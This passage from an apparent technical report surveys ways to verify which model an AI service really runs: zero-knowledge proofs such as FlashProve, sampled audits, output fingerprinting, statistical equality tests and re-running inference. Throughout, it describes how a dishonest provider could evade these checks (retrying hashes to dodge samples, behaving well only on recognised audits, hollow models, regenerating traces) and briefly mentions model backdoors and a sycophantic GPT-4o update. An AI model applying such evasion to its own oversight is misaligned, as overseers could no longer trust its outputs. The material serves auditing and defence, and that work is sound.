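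FlashProve first spends about 39 minutes computing the commitment to the weights, which then serves for about 16 million requests. A service that proved a million replies a day would need a new commitment every 16 days. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the figures for the proofs themselves:

| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
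|---|---|
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Time to check | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times across runs, 94 at the heaviest load |

The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's post as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens by proving 24 requests together, but each batch takes nearly four minutes. A request proved alone takes about a minute, at about 17 tokens a second. In both cases, a user would have read the reply long before the proof arrived.

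The delay matters less to an auditor, and checking the proofs takes little compute. Three processor cores could check 10,000 proofs a day, though the files would take up about 188 GB.

The figure of 72 compares FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running Maverick on eight H100s. Song says the comparison is with *prefill*, in which a model reads existing text all at once. Writing new text usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio may be lower for a service that mostly writes long replies.

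### Limits on length, decoding and arithmetic

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context per request, or roughly 750 English words. The prompt and the reply presumably share this limit, and a long system prompt could use it up before the user asks anything. Longer proofs may be coming, since noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026, gives its limit as 16,000 tokens, though the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

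The proofs also restrict how the model picks its tokens. Chat services normally choose each token partly at random, so almost any text is a possible output of almost any model. If a provider could choose the random numbers afterwards, it could take a reply from a model that is cheaper to run and look for numbers that would have made the committed model produce it. FlashProve handles only greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, and decoding with a fixed *seed*, a number that determines all the random choices.

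Arithmetic causes more trouble because ordinary services calculate in floating point, and the rounding can depend on the chip and on how the server groups requests. Proof systems work with exact integers, so FlashProve proves an integer version of Maverick, based on public weights compressed to 4 bits each. If a provider serves the floating-point model and tries to prove the integer one, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and even an honest provider will then have no valid proof of its reply.

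*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measures this gap in its own proof system. Its integer version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, gave the same next token as the floating-point original at just under 85% of 334,705 positions in a test text. If each token matched independently at that rate, fewer than one in ten million 100-token replies would match in full. FlashProve's integer version may well be more faithful, but even at 99% agreement, only about 37% of such replies would match.

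A provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer model to everyone, but that means changing the product to suit the proof. Song, an independent researcher, proposes a method called FlashProve-Next that leaves the product unchanged. The provider commits in advance to secret limits on how much rounding each kind of operation may introduce, and the proof checks randomly chosen blocks of the calculation against those limits. Song adds that occasional failures to produce a proof would also leak secrets, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden internal values, and an outsider could learn about those values from the pattern of failures.

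This tolerance weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation on every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating would exceed that limit, since sending a request to a cheaper model spoils practically every block. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the number of sampled checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. The system also needs to scale much further. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than Maverick, making a proof took about 103 times as long as the inference.

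### What Anthropic's team proved in Lean

Claude helped build FlashProve, a complicated program. People can find it difficult to check the decisions that Claude made, so the team set out the main security properties in Lean, according to Constantin. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument.

The Lean proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The release also contains two programs that check FlashProve's output, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. According to Pogorelec, the team proved that the Lean checker accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two checkers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ checker is correct but does not rule out a bug that no test triggered.

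FlashProve exists in three versions: the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. Anthropic does not promise that they match. A Lean theorem is only as useful as its statement, so someone has to check the statements against the paper by hand. The team provides an interactive visualiser to help with this.

The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. This poses little risk to an overseer because, if the checker is correct, a bug in the program can produce proofs that fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The developer faces more risk, because a bug could leak weights.

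Song also notes that the Lean theorems on soundness and zero knowledge cover only a single request, and that nobody has yet formalised zero knowledge for batches. The speed of 110 tokens a second depends on batches, so a developer who stayed within the formally proved case would pay about six times as much for each token.

The overseer has to trust only the checking program, the computer it runs on, and the Lean statements that people have read, and to assume that the hash function is secure. Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects the hash-based design to withstand quantum computers.

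### Proving a random sample of replies

Proving only a sample of replies lowers the cost of proving in proportion to the sample's size. If proving a reply costs 72 times as much as producing it, proving a random 1% of replies adds about 72% to the computing bill, and proving 0.1% adds about 7%. At the heaviest load that Anthropic tested, the figures would be 94% and about 9%. Song also resorts to a 1% sample to keep the cost of FlashProve-Next near that of the service itself.

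Suppose a service gives a million replies a day, each using the full 1,024 tokens. By Anthropic's figures, the service needs about one and a half H100s for ordinary inference, and a 0.1% sample would keep one more H100 busy for about two and a half hours. If the provider answered 1% of the day's requests with a cheaper model, the sampling formula gives about a 1 in 23,000 chance that none of the swaps would be detected. If it swapped only ten replies, perhaps all to the same customer, the chance of detecting any of them would be about 1%. A sample therefore supports a claim about the service as a whole, but it gives no proof to a user whose reply was not in it.

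The provider must commit to all the replies before anyone draws the sample. If it knew in advance which requests the overseer would check, it could run the right model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. If the sample were drawn after the replies but without a commitment, the provider could rerun the chosen requests on the right model and submit the new replies in place of the ones users received. Committing to the full day's requests and replies prevents this. Users can help by checking that the commitment includes the replies they got, since the provider might otherwise leave some out.

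The provider must not control how the sample is drawn either. Lim and Yong studied this in a system that samples parts of one calculation, but the same reasoning applies to whole replies. If the sample is chosen by hashing the provider's own records, a cheating provider can change something in them and hash again until the sample misses the false entries. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If a sample would catch the provider 99% of the time, the provider would need a hundred attempts on average, which would take 1.25 seconds. Retrying is impractical against a full proof only because each attempt is far less likely to succeed.

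Lim and Yong therefore want the random number to come from the auditor or from a public source fixed beforehand, and only after an independent service has recorded exactly one set of commitments for each request. A provider can still refuse to supply a proof after seeing an awkward sample, so the overseer needs a rule for missing proofs. It would be sensible to count them as failed.

### Cheaper and weaker checks

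Lim and Yong reduce the work further by proving only part of the calculation behind a reply. Their system divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. It always proves the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer, plus a few others chosen at random. For Llama-2-70B, it proved five of 163 chunks in about 21 minutes on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. But the system chose three of those five chunks at random from the remaining 161, so a single false chunk among the 161 had only a 1.9% chance of discovery. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. A full proof is more likely to catch such a fault because its equations combine every step, so one wrong number affects almost every point the checker could test.

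Anchuri and colleagues propose a single-server protocol that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The server commits to the trace of its computation, then reveals a few entries along random paths from the output back to the input. The protocol's security relies on the statistical regularity that models which behave differently also leave different traces. Tests on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, an image classifier, supported this, and three natural ways of forging a trace failed, though a more sophisticated forgery might work. The protocol suits cases where an overseer can check many replies or where a provider who is caught faces a penalty.

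The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass have a comparable commit-and-audit protocol, CommitLLM, for open-weight models.

*Private inference* can also reduce the overhead of verification. The provider computes on a request that it cannot read, either because the request stays encrypted throughout or because several parties each hold a meaningless share of it. Because the provider has difficulty telling a planted check from ordinary work, verification adds little overhead beyond that of the privacy itself. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), both privacy methods add significant overhead to ordinary computation, and when the request is split into shares, a large part of that overhead is communication between the parties. The possible attacks also depend on the method. When several parties share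 the work, the user generally has to trust them not to pool their shares.

These shortcuts may matter less if the computation needed for full proofs keeps falling. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on how several groups had narrowed the gap over two years. It calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

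### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed weights give this reply to this input, but it is not evidence for a property claim. If someone triggers a backdoor in the weights of the kind that Goldwasser and her colleagues described, the proof of the resulting answer will pass, because the committed model did produce that answer. A proof will also pass if the model gives dangerous advice.

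FlashProve also does not cover the rest of the service. Song points out that neither it nor earlier systems model hidden prompts or hidden reasoning. Anthropic fixed most of Fable 5's problem with conversations about self-harm by changing a system prompt, and a proof about the weights would not show whether that prompt was in place. A provider could separately commit to a safety filter and prove that it ran, which would support an execution claim, but the provider would have to pay for the additional proof.

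One proposed use of FlashProve is to show regulators that a company's chips are busy serving a model, in support of rules on the pace of AI development. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM that undermines this use. If the weights are secret, a provider can fill much of a nominally huge model with zeros or simple patterns, so that it takes little compute to run. Every proof would still be valid, but the chips would have spare capacity for other work.

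The commitment also has to refer to the right model. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". A developer could publish test results for one set of weights and commit to another. When the weights are secret, an outsider needs evidence that the tested weights are the committed ones.

An evaluator could check that it is testing the same weights the public uses by demanding proofs during the test and verifying them against the public service's commitment. With such proofs, METR could have confirmed which weights it was testing in GPT-5.6 Sol without taking OpenAI's word. FlashProve is currently limited to 1,024 tokens, so this would work for short questions but not for the long tasks on which evaluators now test agents.

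## Experiments on recognising a model from its text

A provider that refuses to supply proofs still has to send its customers text, and models differ in how they write. Several research groups have used those differences to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to, without the provider's help. Their tests usually detect an entirely different model, but they are less reliable at detecting a compressed copy of the right model, or a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper one.

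### What the tests compare

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a service normally picks its reply at random according to those probabilities. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives reply y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the service. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the claim that the provider is honest as a null hypothesis:

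H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for all prompts x that the auditor might send

The auditor collects replies from both sources and rejects H₀ if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The *false-alarm rate* is how often a test rejects H₀ when the service is honest, and its *power* is how often it rejects H₀ when the service is dishonest. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 5% power is worthless because it rejects H₀ equally often in both cases. If a test does not reject H₀, the auditor learns only that any difference was too small to detect with that many replies.

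H₀ is about behaviour, whereas an identity claim is about weights. A provider can run the right weights and still violate H₀ by changing a setting. A copy of the model with one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier would have different weights but pass any feasible test of this kind.

### Asking a model its name

Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their compressed versions 500 times each to identify themselves. The answers named at most a model family and its developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked directly about their size or compression, the models were right less than 5% of the time. The researchers then gave three of the models a system prompt saying that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. The models generally identified themselves that way, though a few replies contradicted the prompt.

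Models also get their names wrong without any such instruction, usually because their developers trained them on text from other models. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that SOLAR-10.7B called itself GPT-3 and that Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) also reports false claims, most of which named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

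Reasoning models seem to be better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but never their exact name. So asking a model what it is would not reveal that a provider had swapped a large model for a small one of the same family.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing whole sets of replies. Their test estimates a distance between the two distributions called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

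MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are independent replies from the named model, q and q′ are independent replies from the service, E means the average, and k scores how similar two replies are. The formula adds together the average similarity within each set of replies and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, replies are as similar between sets as within them, and the result is zero. Gao and colleagues score similarity by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token.

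Suppose the named model answers "red" to a question 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the named model match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The squared MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18.

Real samples never give a distance of exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance could produce. One method is to pool the replies, split them randomly into two groups and recompute the distance, repeating this many times. If the true split gives a larger distance than 95% of the random splits, the auditor rejects H₀.

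With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected when somebody had trained a model further on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 produced text that differed from that of the weights Meta had published. The text from one company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from that of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was. This does not show that the company had swapped the model, because a faulty setting could also produce a large distance.

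### Compression and partial substitution

*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes its replies slightly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised versions, using 10,000 training samples from each version. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time.

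Benchmarks did little better, as Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantised on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An auditor also could not look for identical text, because replies from commercial services never exactly matched replies from the researchers' own copy in 100 queries, even with greedy decoding.

Cai and colleagues also ran Gao's test against 8-bit quantisation. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually near its false-alarm rate of about 5%, even when every reply came from the quantised version. This is far below Gao's median power, which also covered watermarks and heavier compression. The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised version.

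The formula explains much of this loss. If a provider sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute R, the service's distribution becomes (1 − ε)P + εR, and its squared MMD from P is ε² times that of R. Substituting 20% of replies therefore gives only 4% of the squared MMD that full substitution would give, and substituting 10% gives only 1%. In the red and blue example, the squared MMD is 0.18 when the provider substitutes every reply and 0.0072 when it substitutes one in five.

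A substitute is easier to detect if it sometimes gives replies that the named model almost never would. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call these replies *tells*. They ask services for random digits or strings of bits, which models produce with characteristic biases. If a substitute gives a tell with probability q and the named model practically never does, the earlier formula for random checks applies with f = εq, so halving the substituted share only doubles the number of queries needed. For typical pairs of distinct commercial models, detecting 5% substitution took roughly 64 queries and detecting 10% took 32. Closely related models lack clear tells, so halving the share quadruples the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues classed 54 of their 272 pairs of commercial models as too hard to separate reliably.

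### What token probabilities add

Some services return each token with the probabilities that the model gave to it and to its most likely alternatives. These probabilities carry much more information than the text. If a model's probability of answering "red" falls from 80% to 79%, an auditor would need thousands of replies to notice the change from the text, but could see it almost directly in the probabilities.

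The reading varies slightly because rounding depends on how the server groups requests. To average out this noise, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" repeatedly, request one token each time, and compare the average probabilities with earlier ones. In tests on open-weight models, this method detected changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

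Of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, only 23% returned token probabilities. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because researchers have used them to work out part of a secret model's internal structure. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers restricted related features after researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full probabilities.

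A dishonest provider can also withhold token probabilities to frustrate auditors. It could use the right model whenever it recognises an audit, or substitute another model so rarely that the tests lose statistical power. Token probabilities do not prevent the first tactic, because the provider can return genuine ones for the requests it recognises.

### Fingerprints from a few questions

Model equality testing checks whether a service matches one named model, while fingerprinting identifies which of many known models it resembles most. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool by Pasquini and colleagues, sends eight prompts, including "Who created you?", requests that a model should refuse, and sentences that mix languages. Even a false answer about a model's maker can help identify the model. For example, Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, which distinguishes it from Phi-3-medium, which gives its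 own name correctly.

Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap on 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt and other settings, and tested it on combinations it had not seen. It identified the right model 95% of the time. Its worst result was about 85%, for Llama-3-70B, which it tended to confuse with a version that another company had trained further. When the researchers left a model out of training and added its fingerprint to the database afterwards, average accuracy was 81%.

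Even one-word answers can be enough to identify a model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) counted how often 94 models gave each answer to prompts such as "Name a smell". Most models answer "lavender", so one that keeps answering "petrichor" stands out. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. A short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

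These figures are for choosing among known candidates, which is easier than testing H₀. A quantised copy will usually still resemble its original more than anything else in the database, so a fingerprint can identify the model correctly without detecting the quantisation.

### Separating honest settings from substitution

More sensitive tests can report a difference even when the model is the same. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open-weight model, and their method could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to quantisation and serving software. Parikh cites a result from *AgentProv* (2026) that when an honest provider adds a system prompt, model equality testing wrongly rejects it 67% of the time, and a rival test does so 53% of the time.

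An honest provider may therefore match any of many legitimate versions of the named model. Statisticians call this a *composite* null hypothesis. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for it in *API-TAIL*. The test relies on the idea that an unusual setting shifts all of a service's replies, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them normal and makes a few very odd.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs the named model's weights over the returned text. For each token, the model gives a *surprisal*, s, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. It also gives the surprisal it would expect on average at that point, H, and the variance, σ². The score for a whole reply is

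z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

If the expected total surprisal under the model is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and the reply's actual total is 58, then z is (58 − 40) / 5 = 3.6. A reply that the model could easily have written usually has a z near zero.

Next, the auditor adjusts for *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. A high temperature makes every reply look somewhat surprising. API-TAIL tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift shared by all the replies. It removes much less of the shift in 20 replies from a different model, because a temperature that made them look normal would make the other 180 look wrong.

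The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the named model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that varied in temperature, system prompt and repetition penalty. For each configuration, they found the count that was exceeded in at most 5% of simulated audits, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. The limits ranged from five to eight high-scoring replies in 200.

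Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses. They tested 26 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that they classed as honest, each offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. No endpoint's false-alarm rate exceeded 0.069, and most were below 0.01. To simulate cheating, they mixed replies from cheaper models with replies from the named one. When 10% of the replies were substituted, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same calibration, adapted versions of model equality testing and another rival test had zero power in the main comparisons.

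All three weak settings involved a provider replacing Qwen3.8-27B with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the power for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests sent as an ordinary user would send them:

| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% of replies | 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
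| Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The last two rows use the same substitute model, hosted by the developer in one case and by another company in the other. With 400 requests, the test's power at 10% substitution rose to 0.93 for the other company's version but stayed at zero for the developer's.

The false-alarm figures also depend on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues relied on the providers' own descriptions and a short check of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so nobody had independently established which weights the 26 endpoints were running. They analysed ten others separately because they used very heavy compression, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One endpoint openly adds a system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits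 with short replies and 99% of those with long ones. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the provider for an explanation, and doesn't by itself prove substitution.

### When the system changes under the same name

Fingerprinting tools and API-TAIL are designed to ignore a changed system prompt or setting as long as the weights are right. Model equality testing and token probabilities can reveal such a change, but they do not distinguish it from a change of weights. For a regulator relying on an earlier safety test, a new system prompt may matter as much as a new model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this as a problem of *referential security*, meaning whether people can later work out which system a safety claim was about.

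Here r(i; c) is the configuration that a name i leads to in circumstances c, such as a date, region or type of account. The name is *stable* over a set of circumstances if r(i; c) is the same in all of them. A name can stop being stable even if the provider stays the same and nobody lies, as when Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's classifiers between June and August.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users found that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and a fingerprinting tool would probably have identified it as GPT-4o the whole time. On Parikh's questions, the favourite answers of 14 models matched those from weeks or months earlier 89% of the time, so the method is good at identifying models but probably poor at detecting small updates.

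Ristea and Mavroudis think fingerprinting a model from outside could detect routine changes if it were designed to, but they don't expect it to prove the model's identity when the provider is trying to hide a change. They suggest dividing the questions into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If answers to the public questions stay the same while answers to the private ones shift, the provider may have tuned its system to the public questions.

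### The need for a reference copy

Each method compares the service with something the auditor already believes to be the named model. API-TAIL needs the model's weights. Model equality testing needs sample replies, either from the weights or from a host the auditor trusts. Fingerprinting needs a correctly labelled database.

Those labels can be wrong. Parikh collected reference answers through OpenRouter without recording which provider had supplied them, then used them in an audit of resellers. For Mistral Small 3.2, an estimated 17% of the reference answers came from the developer's own endpoint, which the audit flagged as a mismatch. Replacing the references with answers from matching endpoints did not change the verdict, but it did not show whether the developer or the other hosts were serving the model properly called Mistral Small 3.2.

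With an open-weight model, an auditor can avoid this problem by downloading the weights and running them. The auditor then only has to trust the copy and the machine it runs on, and assume that the provider can't pick out the test questions.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, so an outsider's reference replies must come from a service that the developer runs or authorises. Comparing a reseller's replies with those from the developer's own service can expose a dishonest reseller, but it cannot check the developer. METR could have saved replies from its early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and compared them with the public service's replies after release. A difference would have revealed a change, but a match would have shown only that two services under OpenAI's control behaved alike on those questions.

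## Experiments on re-running a model's computation

An auditor who has a model's weights can check whether a service is using them without relying on writing style. The auditor takes a question, the service's reply and the settings used to produce it, repeats the computation on a trusted machine, and sees whether the same reply comes out. A match is good evidence that the service is using those weights. The auditor has to trust its copy of the weights, its machine, and the record of the service's inputs and outputs.

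Checking a reply this way takes less work than writing it, because a single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction for every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. Re-running therefore takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires the weights. For closed models such as Claude or GPT, only the developer and anyone it gives access to the weights can do it.

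### Why the same input can give different outputs

The obvious test is whether the two outputs are identical, and it often fails even when everybody is honest. Models calculate in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each step. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, as in an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

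(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum to about 16 digits. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order slightly changes its scores for the possible next tokens. Usually the same token is still chosen. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the change can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on different text.

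According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model can give different replies to the same prompt mainly because *batch size* varies. A server handles several users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many there are, so one user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab says this rarely matters when running a language model. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

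The type of GPU can also change the result, because different types use different software routines for the same multiplication, and their specialised circuits round in ways that Nvidia does not document. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test multiplications through Nvidia's standard library on three types of GPU, and none gave identical results on all three.

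The random choice of tokens is the easiest cause of differences between runs to remove, since a checker who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's service thousands of requests with fixed seeds. Replies to the same request still differed, but only at a few positions.

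### Fixing the order of operations

One response is to make inference exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in which a language model adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. For example, when the attention operation covers 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split them evenly among the available cores, say into four pieces of 250. The rewritten software uses a fixed piece size, such as 256, however busy the server is, so it always splits the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

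A test job took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one, which was a slowdown of about 62%. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program. LMSYS still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging, and the mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models. The slowdown may since have become much smaller. According to Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in April 2026 that the repeatable software for its V4 models, which are mixtures of experts, had minimal overhead.

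These methods give the same answer every time on one type of GPU, but an auditor may not own the type that the provider uses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reduced the problem by calculating with more digits, which makes rounding errors too small to change most tokens. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, which sets the order of every addition based only on the calculation's dimensions and uses only the GPU's standard arithmetic, which rounds the same way on every type. All seven test multiplications matched bit for bit on the three GPUs, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier method. ReproFuse covers only the model's linear layers, where most of the computation happens, so other parts could in principle still differ between GPUs.

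### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that providers do not need to change their software. If rounding depends on known conditions, a provider can record those conditions and a checker can recreate them. Cankaya lists the type of GPU, the exact weights in their compressed form, the way the work is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one number per step.

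In tests with unmodified software, runs that shared these conditions gave identical results, even on GPUs rented from two different companies. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results, for example, were not repeatable for this reason.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. On a text of 4,000 tokens, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in the part of a small model that relates each token to earlier ones. The program is slow, so an auditor would run it on a random sample of replies. By the sampling formula, checking 3,200 replies gives about a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one in a thousand. For a model with 100 billion active weights and requests of average length, Cankaya's figures imply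 that these checks would keep at least 30 server processors busy for a day. A regulator could manage that, but the program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models.

With this approach, rounding errors can reveal unreported requests. If a provider secretly processes additional requests alongside the reported ones, the batch size changes, and the rounding in the reported replies may not match the reported batch. Software that makes rounding independent of batch size, such as the method from Thinking Machines Lab, removes this evidence, so an overseer who wants to detect unreported requests might prefer that the provider not use it.

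### Accepting small differences

The other response is to let the two computations differ slightly and test whether the difference is too large for rounding to explain. This suits a provider that runs its own software on a mix of GPUs and may be unable or unwilling to record everything on Cankaya's list.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider keep a small sample of the model's internal values. For every 32 new tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The system encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of about 262,000 for the full set. A checker re-runs the model over the finished text and compares the resulting values with the saved ones. It rejects the reply if the scale (the floating-point exponent) differs for more than 90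 of the 128 values, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. When the provider and the checker ran the same model on different hardware or software, the scale always matched for at least 100 of the 128 values.

TOPLOC raised no false alarms in these tests and detected every substitution among four models. It also detected every hidden system prompt that the researchers tried, including instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement and instructions to praise tacos. It detected when a provider claimed 32-bit arithmetic but used 16-bit. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was much smaller, and Ong and colleagues thought that distinguishing the two reliably might require matching hardware.

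A provider can also defeat TOPLOC by writing the reply with a small model and then running the named model over the finished text. This produces the right internal values even though the named model did not write the reply. Karvonen and colleagues note that this weakness affects every method that checks only internal values, including their own, *Activation-DiFR*. This method multiplies the values by a random matrix to get a short fingerprint, and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. With two tokens, it could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The researchers argue that a cheating provider would still have to run the named model over the text. This is only partly reassuring because, by their own figures, doing so takes a third to a fifth of the work of generating the text with that model.

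### Using the seed to check each word

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, *Token-DiFR*, checks the choice of words as well. It uses a common way of picking tokens at random. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, the serving program adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, and the token with the highest total wins:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

A checker who knows the seed gets the same gᵢ, so only rounding in the ℓᵢ can make an honest provider's choice differ from the checker's. The method scores each token by how far its total falls below the checker's highest total. Suppose the checker's totals are 5.30 for "red", 5.29 for "blue" and 2.10 for "green". In the provider's reply, "red" would score zero, "blue" 0.01 and "green" 3.20. Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.01, but 3.20 would be very hard to explain. The checker caps extreme scores and averages the rest over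 many tokens.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty service scores higher than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
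|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

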